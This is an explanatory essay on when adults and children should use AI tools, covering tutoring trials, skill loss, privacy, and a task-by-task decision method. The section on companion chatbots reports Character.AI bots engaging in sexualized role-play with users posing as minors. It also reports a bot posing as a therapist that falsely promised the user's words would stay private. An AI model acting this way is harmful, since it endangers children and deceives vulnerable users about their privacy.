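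The penalty varies with the task and the workplace. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judge others much more harshly for using AI on social tasks than for using it to write code or organize a schedule. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, people hardly see AI users as lazy in companies that celebrate AI, though Atlassian sells workplace software and has an interest in that finding. Most of the experiments asked people to judge strangers, while people who have worked together for years have better evidence of each other's competence than whether they use a chatbot.

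Someone can therefore feel pressure both to use AI and to hide it. One student in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) silently judges classmates who use ChatGPT, and so avoids using it in front of strangers. If many people hide their use, nobody can tell how many abstain. Claiming to abstain doesn't help much either. Participants in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment destroyed 11.5% of the bonus of people who said they hadn't used AI, compared with 9.7% when participants could see that this was true.

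### What groups can do

In the first version of the two-student example, a promise to abstain isn't enough, because each student still gains 1 point by breaking it. A rule against using AI works if the expected penalty is more than 1 point. If a teacher catches one cheat in five, the penalty has to be worth more than 5 points. A teacher can avoid relying on detection by having students write in class or answer questions aloud, so that AI can't improve their rank.

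Teachers can also stop grading on a curve. If they grade each student against a fixed standard, one student's use of AI no longer lowers another's grade. Students would still be tempted to use AI to raise their own grades, but they would not have to fear falling behind classmates who use it.

Rules against AI have drawbacks too. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) warns that students who obey a ban lose out if others ignore it, and that a ban may hurt those who learn most from AI. In its survey, 85.1% of AI users used the tools to explain concepts, which can help them learn. A ban limited to the skill a course is meant to teach would do less harm. Front Porch Republic's *The Student's Dilemma* (2024) also points out that relying more on supervised tests makes each test matter more.

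In *Why My Students Shouldn’t Use AI Either*, Schultz (2025) describes banning AI from a philosophy class, partly to give students a "refuge" from the pressure to use it. A student who would rather write without AI can do so there without having to justify it or falling behind classmates who follow the rule.

Adults can make similar agreements. Prospect describes how Amish elders discuss what a new technology would do to family, community and spiritual life before their church decides how far to accept it. The church often compromises. Amish communities do without cars and household electricity, but their woodworking shops have sophisticated tools that run on compressed air. Because members give up cars together, none of them has to be the only person they know without one.

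A study group or a team of colleagues could agree to write first drafts without AI, and would notice more easily than a large class if someone broke the agreement. But an agreement covers only the people who make it. Schultz's students will compete for jobs with graduates who used AI throughout, and DC Comics competes with publishers that made no such promise. Agreements therefore relieve the most pressure when people compete mainly with others in the same group, as students graded on a curve do.

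## Deciding for children

Most adults who use AI bear the consequences themselves, but parents decide for their children, who are still forming most of their skills and are years away from working life.

### How childhood changes the two arguments

An 8-year-old today will turn 18 in 2036. AI tools will have changed so much by then that little of what the child learns about them now is likely to be useful. Saving time also matters less for children than for adults, because a child who uses AI to finish a page of long division sooner gets less practice. In the worked example of when to start, learning the tools later took at most 40 hours, which a teenager could fit into one summer holiday. The skill-gap argument is therefore weak for young children, but it is stronger for a 17-year-old who will soon apply to employers that expect AI use.

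The case for caution is stronger for children than for adults, because children have more skills left to form. A child who lets AI do fractions may never learn them, and will then struggle with algebra, which depends on them. Cash and colleagues do not rule out that early use also reduces basic abilities such as memory and attention.

Parents also have reason to prefer mistakes that are easy to undo, since the child didn't choose the risk. Someone who starts using AI late can catch up fairly quickly, while someone who reaches secondary school unable to write a paragraph needs much longer. But withholding AI can also cause harm that is slow to undo. If nobody at home or school has time to explain fractions, a child without an AI tutor may never learn them, so it matters whether AI tutors help children learn.

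### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested an AI tutor for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and practice problems, during their daily remedial sessions. They could also ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Khanmigo gives hints and guiding questions but not answers. The other grades had their usual remedial sessions, which in most schools included some maths software without an AI tutor.

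Being in a chosen grade raised maths scores by about 0.06 SDs over a school year. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more, though chance could explain the difference. These averages include pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions. For those who took part throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14 SDs, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to above about 56% of it. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, emphasizes the larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

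Pupils made little use of Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of the 563 pupils with matched records sent it at least one message. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open automatically, but pupils didn't write more.

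The gain may therefore have come from practice rather than from AI. Earlier research cited by Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils using Khan Academy without Khanmigo gained 0.0047 to 0.0086 SDs per hour of practice. Pupils in the chosen grades practised for about 11 hours in the second year, so the expected gain from practice alone was 0.05 to 0.10 SDs. The actual gain was 0.08 SDs. But pupils got the website and Khanmigo together, so this doesn't prove that Khanmigo added nothing.

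Other schools have had the same problem. LA School Report describes an AI tutoring programme that pupils were expected to use for an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Khan told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee results highlighted "how much motivation matters".

### When adults run the sessions

Teachers gave pupils more guidance in an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, invited first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, to sign up, and drew lots to decide who could attend. The programme ran for six weeks, with twelve 90-minute sessions. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot based on GPT-4. A teacher gave them a prepared opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around and kept them on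 task.

On a pencil-and-paper test afterwards, pupils who had won a place scored 0.24 SDs higher in English than those who hadn't. They also scored 0.21 SDs higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. De Simone and colleagues equate the programme's gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This comparison implies that an ordinary year in those schools adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SDs, which is why the equivalent in years is so large.

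The trial can't show how much of this the chatbot caused. Pupils in the programme got up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room, while the others got none, and twelve sessions with a textbook might also have helped. In addition, 36% of pupils with a place and 50% of those without missed the final test. The researchers checked how much this could have distorted the result and still found a gain. However, leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the overall score from 0.31 to 0.16 SDs. Pupils who were already doing well, or whose families were better off, gained more, so a programme like this could help everyone who attends and still widen the gap between them.

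A trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra hours. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that teachers in 48 maths classes were asked to use Google's AI tutor in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.029). Google makes the tutor and helped to run the trial, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

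*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a 2025 trial in which 165 British pupils had even closer supervision. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils who had the checked AI were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than those who had the human tutor alone.

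In all three trials, an adult or the software started the conversation, whereas pupils in Tennessee mostly had to ask for help. Adult involvement may matter more than the AI. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) examines schools in India that set aside supervised time for Khan Academy. Practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The researchers credit the supervision rather than the technology.

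A parent who buys a tutoring app and leaves the child alone with it is therefore likely to see results closer to those in Tennessee than those in Nigeria. An ordinary chatbot could lead to worse results than either, as it did for the Turkish students who practised with one.

### Which skills to learn

A school could use AI to teach children well and still prepare them badly if it teaches skills that AI will soon make less valuable. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, calls this the AI-driven education trap.

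In Peterson's model, a school divides pupils' time between routine coding and negotiation. AI makes coding easier to teach, but it also does more of the coding at work, so coders' wages fall. Negotiation is harder to teach with AI and harder for AI to replace. A school that considers only how fast pupils learn will spend more time on coding as AI improves. A school that foresees the fall in wages will spend less, and the difference in coding time between the two schools grows as AI spreads.

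Suppose a class splits 10 hours a week between coding and another skill, each skill grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and both pay equally. The best split is 5 hours each. If AI makes coding lessons 20% more effective, a school that goes by today's wages will raise coding to 5.9 hours. But if coding wages will have fallen by 40% when the pupils start work, the best amount is 3.4 hours. If they will have fallen by only 10%, it is 5.4 hours, and the school is right to teach more coding than before. Peterson's conclusion that schools should cut back depends on assuming that AI lowers the value of a skill by more than it improves the teaching.

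There is only weak evidence that the skills that are easy to teach with AI are also easy for AI to replace. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help to teach 90 skills. Peterson compared their ratings with a language model's ranking of how easily AI could replace each skill at work over the next five to ten years, and found a moderate correlation of 0.38. The ratings and the ranking are both predictions rather than measurements of learning or wages.

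The educators thought AI less useful for teaching traits such as perseverance. Peterson fears that schools will neglect these traits, because tests don't measure them and because children develop them through the effort that AI removes.

Peterson also considers a case in which an intermediate level of skill is the least valuable. People with basic coding knowledge could still oversee AI, and experts could still design complex systems, but AI would do the work in between. But people have to pass through the intermediate level to become experts, so this is a reason to keep learning past it rather than to avoid the skill altogether.

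Parents can't know what any skill will pay in 2040. They have better grounds for protecting skills that other learning depends on, such as reading, writing and arithmetic. AI can already do all three, but a child needs them to study almost anything else and to notice when an answer makes no sense.

### What teenagers do on their own

Most American teenagers have already used AI, usually without a trained teacher present. According to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, 64% of the 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in a Pew survey had used a chatbot, and more than a quarter used one daily. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. The survey, conducted in September and October 2025, didn't cover younger children.

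Few teens rely on chatbots for most of their schoolwork. CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* reports that 10% do all or most of it with a chatbot's help, 21% some, 23% a little and 45% none. Pew, whose survey produced these figures, didn't ask whether teens had used chatbots to write essays or produce other assignments, so they don't show how many hand over work that would have taught them something.

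Some young people want nothing to do with AI. *3 reasons kids hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an April 2026 Gallup survey of Generation Z, people born from about 1997 to 2012. In the survey, 22% were excited about AI, down 14 points from 2025, and 31% were angry about it, up 9 points. Teenagers who refuse to use AI often complain that it devalues art, makes people lazy, harms the environment and is fake.

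A rough estimate suggests that about 19% of Americans under 30 neither use AI nor want to, compared with about 25% of those 65 and over. It combines a survey by the research company Numerator with Pew's figures for adults who never use chatbots, and the age groups don't match exactly. Lichtenberg concludes instead that older Americans are more open to AI than young ones. In the Numerator survey, 57% of Generation Z non-users were not open to adopting AI, compared with 32% of baby boomer non-users. But far fewer young people are non-users, and those who remain are likely to be the most determined to avoid AI.

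A parent whose 14-year-old refuses to use AI has little reason to insist on it. The teenager can learn to use it later, and one who objects to having a machine do their thinking has a good motive to practise thinking for themselves.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or another character, and people use them mainly for company. A trial of chatbots for study help can't show whether companion chatbots are safe. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that 12% of the teenagers in Pew's survey had used chatbots for advice or emotional support, though not necessarily companion chatbots.

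Much of the evidence of harm to minors comes from individual cases and from tests in which adults pose as children. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes an MIT database that describes Character.AI's chatbots grooming users who posed as minors and engaging in sexualized role-play with them. Such tests show what a chatbot may say to a child, but not how many children it harms.

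Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users could create characters and talk to them for as long as they liked. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters. His mother sued the company later that year, accusing it of abusing her son and causing his death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*). Several other families sued, and the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount.

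These cases were settled, so no court ruled on whether the chatbots caused the deaths. A child in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a death after heavy use doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. But parents can object to a chatbot having sexual conversations with a 14-year-old whether or not it caused a death.

In 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy official asked for an independent privacy adviser, while Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data.

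The first bidder was a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the proposed deal didn't limit how the company could use or resell the data. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They said the sale covered private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

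The same bidder won the auction in early December with an offer of over $32 million. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would keep the service running and receive users' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The announcement left it unclear what happens to chats that adults wrote as minors, which the attorneys general also wanted to protect. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age when they signed up.

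During a test by consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". A chatbot can't guarantee that, because the company stores the conversation and may one day have a new owner. Children should know this before they confide in a chatbot.

### What the official advice rests on

UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) recommends that children be at least 13 before they talk to chatbots on their own. American online-privacy law also stops requiring a parent's consent at 13, but research has not found that AI becomes safe for learning at that age. In its guidance on AI and children, which is mainly for governments and companies, UNICEF asks them to protect children's safety, privacy and development. It doesn't give parents a starting age.

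In its 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents, the American Psychological Association says that AI can help students brainstorm, organize and understand material if they know its limits. But it calls for safeguards around simulated relationships, partly because adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, goes further and advises against companion chatbots for anyone under 18.

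The American Academy of Pediatrics' best-known advice for the youngest children predates chatbots. In 2016 it recommended avoiding screens, except for video calls, before 18 months and limiting children aged 2 to 5 to about an hour a day of good programmes. Those limits drew on research into television and tablets, so applying them to a talking toy with no screen takes some guesswork.

The advice on study help has the most direct support, but only for older pupils, because the trials in Tennessee, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Britain all took place in middle or secondary schools. Oreopoulos and Low mention a study in which younger American pupils used an AI reading platform for only minutes a week. Human tutors got them to use it more, but their reading didn't improve. Advice to keep younger children away from chatbots, and all minors away from companions, is therefore largely precautionary.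 It is still reasonable, because a child loses little by waiting a few years for either.

### An AI-free childhood or early supervised use

The case for keeping AI out of childhood starts from how people learn skills. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people develop an ability by trying something, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the trials in which people learned less after AI did the task they needed to practise.

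An adult can try to use AI only where it doesn't replace useful practice, but a 7-year-old can't be expected to know which practice is useful, and a parent can't watch every request. Not using AI for schoolwork is a rule that even a young child can follow. If that rule turns out to be a mistake, the child has to learn some software at 16, whereas a child whose family was wrong to allow AI may have to relearn how to write.

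This argument is weakest for children who would otherwise get no help. Oreopoulos and Low put the average gain from human tutoring at about 0.3 standard deviations, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year. The Tennessee programme cost about $15. Wealthy parents who refuse AI can hire a tutor instead, but children from other families may be left with schoolwork they can't finish.

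Supporters of early supervised use can also point out that children will encounter AI anyway, through search engines and friends. A teenager who first uses it alone at 18 has nobody nearby to point out wrong answers. A 12-year-old who asks a chatbot about a football team they know well, with a parent beside them, may discover how confidently it can be wrong. Such lessons could plausibly last, but the school trials don't show whether they do. Pupils in Nigeria scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on questions about AI after six weeks, but this gain in knowledge doesn't prove that they will judge its answers better as adults.

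The teachers who supervised students in those trials had training, prepared prompts and a fixed time for each session. A parent who cooks dinner while a child does homework with a chatbot provides much less supervision.

The two positions conflict less once the child's age and circumstances are clear. A 7-year-old who has adults to explain things gains little from AI and has more skills left to learn than an older child, so avoiding AI is sensible. A 15-year-old who is failing English and has no tutor has much more to gain from regular sessions with a chatbot that asks questions, provided an adult takes part. Neither position supports giving a child a companion chatbot, because the benefits found in schools came from lessons that adults planned and supervised.

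## How to decide task by task and check the result

In *Should You Use AI for a Task?* (July 2026), Bruce Schneier suggested asking whether a task is work or the gym. Schneier, a security expert who teaches public policy at Harvard and the University of Toronto, got the comparison from the AI researcher Daniel Miessler. Someone whose job is to move heavy boxes across a room should use a forklift if one is available. A forklift is no use at the gym, because the point is to lift the weights yourself. Likewise, AI is fine for a task that just has to get done, but not for one where the point is the effort. Nobody needs the policy memos Schneier sets as homework; he assigns them because writing them teaches students to think.

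The test applies only if AI can do the task reliably, which isn't always easy to tell. Schneier lists legal briefs among the jobs AI does well. A reader replied that courts have penalized many lawyers for AI-written briefs that cite nonexistent authorities.

### Most tasks are both

Another reader, who signs as Lambda, raised the main objection, that tasks are rarely pure work or pure gym because people mostly get better at things while trying to get something done. A programmer who tracks down a bug by reading the code also learns how the code works, and would learn much less from the same repair if AI found the bug. A student's essay also has two purposes, to train the student to think and to convince a teacher that they can. That may be why Schneier's students use AI even though they hear the gym speech in every class.

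A third reader, Bcs, points out that people may need a skill in reserve even for pure work. AI lets them build systems more complicated than they could manage alone. When such a system becomes too complicated for the AI as well, nobody can repair it.

Both objections are sound, but they only rule out sorting whole jobs into two categories. A person can decide separately for each part of a job, or use AI for a job on Monday and do the same job alone on Friday for practice. Suppose the programmer fixes ten bugs a week, each of which takes an hour alone and 20 minutes with AI. Fixing two of them alone takes an extra 80 minutes a week and gives the programmer about 100 bugs' worth of practice a year. Setting that number in advance also helps prevent the spiral in Huang and Vishnoi's model, in which people delegate more whenever AI does better than they do.

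### Five questions

Before using AI for a task, or for part of one, a person can ask:

1. Does the practice matter, or only the result?
2. Is the skill already there?
3. Could the person spot a wrong answer?
4. What would a mistake cost?
5. What private information would the tool receive?

The answers lead to one of three choices: not using AI, using it after a first attempt, or delegating the task to it. People who are still learning a skill and need the practice should try the task first and then get help, or do without AI if it would do the part they are trying to learn. People who already have the skill and want to keep it can delegate most of the time and do a fixed share of the work alone. If only the result matters, delegating makes sense as long as the last three answers allow it.

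The third and fourth questions belong together, because the cost of a mistake determines how much checking is worthwhile. Checking pays if

c < p × d × M

where c is the time it takes to check, p is the chance of a mistake, d is the share of mistakes the check would catch, and M is the time a mistake would cost. Suppose AI makes a mistake in 2% of documents, and a ten-minute check catches 80% of those. Checking is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than 625 minutes, or about ten hours. A wrong date in a note to a friend costs far less than that, and an invented case in a court filing could cost far more.

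Even after the check, one document in 250 would contain a mistake, which is too many for drug prescriptions. For someone who knows nothing about the subject, d is close to zero and rereading won't help. They need a reliable source to compare the answer with or a person who can judge it. If they have neither and a mistake would be serious, they shouldn't use AI for the task.

### What the tool receives

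The fifth question can rule out a tool that passes all the others. Chatbot companies commonly store conversations, and some use them to train new models unless the user opts out. A bankrupt company may try to sell stored conversations, as Character.AI did in 2026. A sensible rule is to type nothing that would do serious harm if a stranger read it, which excludes passwords and other people's medical details or secrets.

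People can often get help from an AI tool without giving it private details. A manager who wants help wording a difficult email can replace the names of the employee and the project with invented ones. Removing names isn't always enough, though, because a letter about "the only dentist in the village" identifies the dentist to anyone who knows the village.

Using an agent takes more care than using a chatbot because the agent may be able to open a whole mailbox or folder, including files unrelated to the task. A person can give the agent a folder with copies of only the files it needs. At work, the employer's rules about approved tools come first. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers may also have a legal duty of confidentiality, which they have to meet by getting their clients' consent or using an approved system. A model that runs entirely on the person's own computer doesn't send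 the information to a company, but it may be less capable.

### Making help a little harder to get

Some habits that might protect a skill have been tested, mostly in short trials. One is to make asking for help less convenient. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order, earning a point for each puzzle. For 20 minutes in the middle, two of three randomly assigned groups could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged. People who gave up 0.1 points per request asked for help 6.67 times on average, and those who gave up 0.18 points asked 3.33 times, though the evidence for this difference is weak (one-sided p < 0.10).

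When they later worked alone, people who had asked for help did worse than people who hadn't. This doesn't show that asking made them worse, because they chose whether to ask. The 75 people who hadn't asked also appear to include both people who chose not to and the 42 who never had the option.

Comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them avoids this problem. In the final phase all three were about equally accurate, but the group that had cheap help earlier took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had none. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01), although it was one of several the researchers tested. Individuals who reasoned longer before asking for help improved more, while how often they asked made no difference. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that waiting before asking may matter more than asking less often.

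*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways to discourage people from asking for answers. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if they asked for it. Among those who had this assistant without any further measures, 39% asked for a full answer at least once. This group got 62% of the test right, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Having to ask for answers may have protected their learning, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include an assistant that gave answers straight away.

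Some participants also got a short note after each problem that described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for next time. They asked for full answers less often than people who had the assistant without the notes, and got about 66% of the test right, compared with 60%. After asking for one full answer, they asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% without notes. Both main results only narrowly passed the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned. People with the notes did about as well as those who had no AI, so the notes may have prevented a loss but didn't produce extra learning.

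Rewarding other participants with points didn't work. They earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. They used the assistant less, but they didn't ask for significantly fewer full answers or do better on the test. Someone who wants to copy the method that worked could write a line after each task about what the AI did and what they did, though a line they write themselves might not have the same effect.

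### Trying first

The best-known advice is to try a task alone before asking AI. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found that whether this improves the result depends on how much time people have. The study's 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had polluted. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging the documents.

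| When participants could use the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better with the chatbot from the start than with it only at the end, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they began alone. The overall reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, but no two of the 30-minute scores differ significantly. In an earlier trial run without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, so 10 minutes was about half the time the task normally takes.

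Trying first also had benefits that the essay score doesn't measure. Among people who had 30 minutes, those who used the chatbot only at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. People who had the chatbot throughout could summarize about two of the seven documents afterwards, while people who worked alone could summarize three.

Better work doesn't necessarily mean more learning. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) had 97 graduate students write hints for someone whose code contained mistakes. The best hints came from students who wrote their own, then saw one by AI and revised theirs. These students took more than twice as long as the other groups in the first week, and they did no better on a test at the end of the course. Some also copied redundant or wrong points from the AI's hint.

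*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) studied 105 students who were working to understand a text. Those who could use AI only when software allowed it did better on a later test than those with unrestricted access, and judged their own performance more accurately. People at home don't have such software, but they can set a 15-minute timer and wait until it goes off before opening a chatbot.

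### What to ask for

After a first attempt, the safest way to use AI is to ask for comments on it. Clive Robinson, a fourth reader of Schneier's essay, recommends AI for criticism and review but not for writing. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) similarly suggests tools that comment on a student's own mathematical proof. In that study, early access to AI raised students' homework scores but made no significant difference to their scores on the next exam. Richardson and colleagues give other examples of help that leaves the work with the learner, such as offering a counterexample or pointing out an ambiguity without resolving it.

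But withholding answers can go too far. Richardson and colleagues cite a small study in which people did better on an immediate test after using a chatbot that answered every question than after using one that replied with its own questions, because most users of the second lost interest. A learner who is still stuck after two hints may do better to read the solution, close it and write it out from memory.

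Prompts to stop and think can also make people more careful with an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested them on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to their mental load. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), 40 students searched with AI, and prompts to pause and consider other perspectives led them to explore more topics and ask more follow-up questions. Broader searching doesn't guarantee a better conclusion, but asking what an answer takes for granted before using it is an easy habit to adopt.

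Beginners can quickly learn to ask for this kind of help. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports that brief instruction improved the requests of students in a first programming course. The test scored how they worded a request for help with learning; it didn't measure what they learned.

### How junior developers protect their learning

In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. They most often decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result, rather than on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". The developers and interns gave AI standard jobs such as page layouts and automated tests, but made decisions about a program's overall design and the client's own rules themselves.

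Two of them described what happened when they broke this rule. One had AI connect a program to Google Maps without understanding how it worked, and still felt uneasy after asking a colleague to review it. The other let AI write a rule for a financial project without knowing the rule well. The client noticed a mistake, and the team had to undo operations.

Checking protects the product better than it protects learning, since someone can confirm that code works without being able to write it. Some of the developers therefore also refused to use any code they didn't understand, or questioned the AI's suggestions until they did. Some kept practising without AI, by solving exercises or doing some tasks by hand. These are their own accounts, and nobody measured whether the habits worked.

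More experienced programmers have adopted similar rules. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 74% of surveyed practitioners saw over-dependence as a risk. Three of its 20 interviewees used to hand unfamiliar tasks straight to AI but now learn about them first. One interviewee builds a small trial project before using a new technology in earnest.

### Three cases

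A novice programmer three months into a course has to write a program that adds up expenses by category. The practice matters, and they don't yet have the skill. They can spot some mistakes by working out the totals for five expenses by hand and comparing them with the program's, but they may not think to test a refund. A mistake would lose them a few marks. They can avoid the privacy problem by inventing the expenses instead of using their real bank statement.

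So the student spends half an hour on the program before showing the AI their code and asking for a hint about the first mistake. They can follow the AI's instructions from the start when installing the programming software, because the course doesn't teach installation and they can easily tell whether it worked. In a first job, the same person would need a stricter rule for code that handles customers' money, since a mistake there could do far more harm than one in coursework.

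A planning officer with 15 years' experience has a deadline to advise a council on a developer's offer, a job that usually takes three hours. Only the result matters today, and the officer already has the skill. They could spot a wrong figure by checking the document it came from. A mistake in the recommendation could be very expensive, while one in the layout would hardly matter. The offer is confidential, so the officer can use only a tool that the council has approved for such documents.

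If the officer has the whole afternoon free, they should read the documents and write down a view, then ask AI for the best case against it. If they have only an hour, Zhi and colleagues' results favour starting with AI summaries. The officer should then check every figure the recommendation depends on, even if that leaves no time to polish the text. AI can format the report in either case. If deadlines are this short every week, the officer will get little practice at reading documents closely, so they should do the next unhurried case without AI.

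**A parent of a twelve-year-old** is deciding whether the child should use an AI tool to write a page about why the Roman Empire fell. The practice matters because the child is still learning to write and to weigh explanations. A twelve-year-old would probably miss a plausible mistake, though a parent who looks things up might catch it. One wrong fact would do little harm, but a habit of handing over the writing would do much more. The tool doesn't need the child's name, school or photograph. The child is also below the age at which UNESCO would let children talk to chatbots on their own.

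So the child writes the page without AI. If they don't understand inflation, the parent can ask a chatbot for a simple explanation, read it first and talk it through with them. The parent can also give the chatbot a task of their own, such as making up ten questions about the Romans, because the child still gets the practice of answering them. The parent still has to check the questions, because a wrong one would teach the child something false.

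### A monthly check

People are poor judges of whether AI is affecting their skills. Nearly all the developers Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed said that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves. Performance with AI isn't a reliable guide either. In the logic-puzzle experiment, predicting how well people would do alone from how well they did with help available gave an overestimate. People can only find out by doing the task without AI.

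A person who wants to keep a skill can do one typical task a month without AI and compare the result with an earlier baseline. To set the baseline, they do five similar tasks alone and record the time and number of errors for each. Both matter because people can keep their accuracy by slowing down, as those with easy access to help did in the puzzle experiment. Adding the time needed to fix the errors to the time spent on the task combines the two measures into one number. A report that took 50 minutes and contained two errors, each needing 5 minutes to fix, counts as 60 minutes.

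One bad month means little, because even if nothing has changed and the tasks are equally hard, a new result has a 1 in 6 chance of being worse than all five in the baseline. The chance that two new results will both be worse than all five is only 1 in 21, because the two worst of seven results are equally likely to be any of 21 pairs. Two such months in a row are therefore a reasonable signal to practise more. Over several years this rule will still give some false alarms, but they will lead only to a few hours of unneeded practice.

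The sample should test what AI has taken over. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that with AI they break problems into parts less, read less documentation and make less use of the debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find faults. A programmer's monthly task could therefore be to find a bug rather than write a function. Each task should be new, because someone who repeats one may just remember the answer.

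Learners should expect to improve, so results that stay level are a warning sign. They can also use an exercise from *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), in which students copy an AI's solution, do something else for a while and then try a similar problem alone. Students who fail the second problem learned less from the solution than it seemed.

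### Too much use and needless abstention

The monthly check can miss problems that show up in everyday habits. Some of these are signs of too much use, and others suggest that a person is avoiding AI for no good reason:

| | Sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Too much use | Opening a chatbot before reading the task properly | Write down a first idea, or work for 15 minutes, before asking |
| Too much use | Being unable to explain work one has handed in | Explain each part aloud before handing it in, and redo any part that defeats the explanation |
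| Too much use | Accepting answers unchecked when busy | Delegate only tasks in which a mistake is cheap |
| Too much use | Two bad monthly checks in a row | Double the share of tasks done alone until the results recover |
| Needless abstention | Spending hours a week on routine tasks that offer no useful practice | Delegate one of them for two weeks, and time it with and without AI |
| Needless abstention | Staying stuck on something that a good explanation would clear up | Ask for the explanation, then finish the task alone |
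| Needless abstention | Judging AI by an attempt from a year or more ago | Try a current tool on a task with a known answer |

People can avoid AI needlessly without noticing, because they don't see the time or learning they have missed. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students learned about a quarter more in a single session when they had access to AI, though rule-breaking on the test may explain part of that. Someone who objects to AI on principle has a reason to accept such losses, so the signs in the table don't apply to them.

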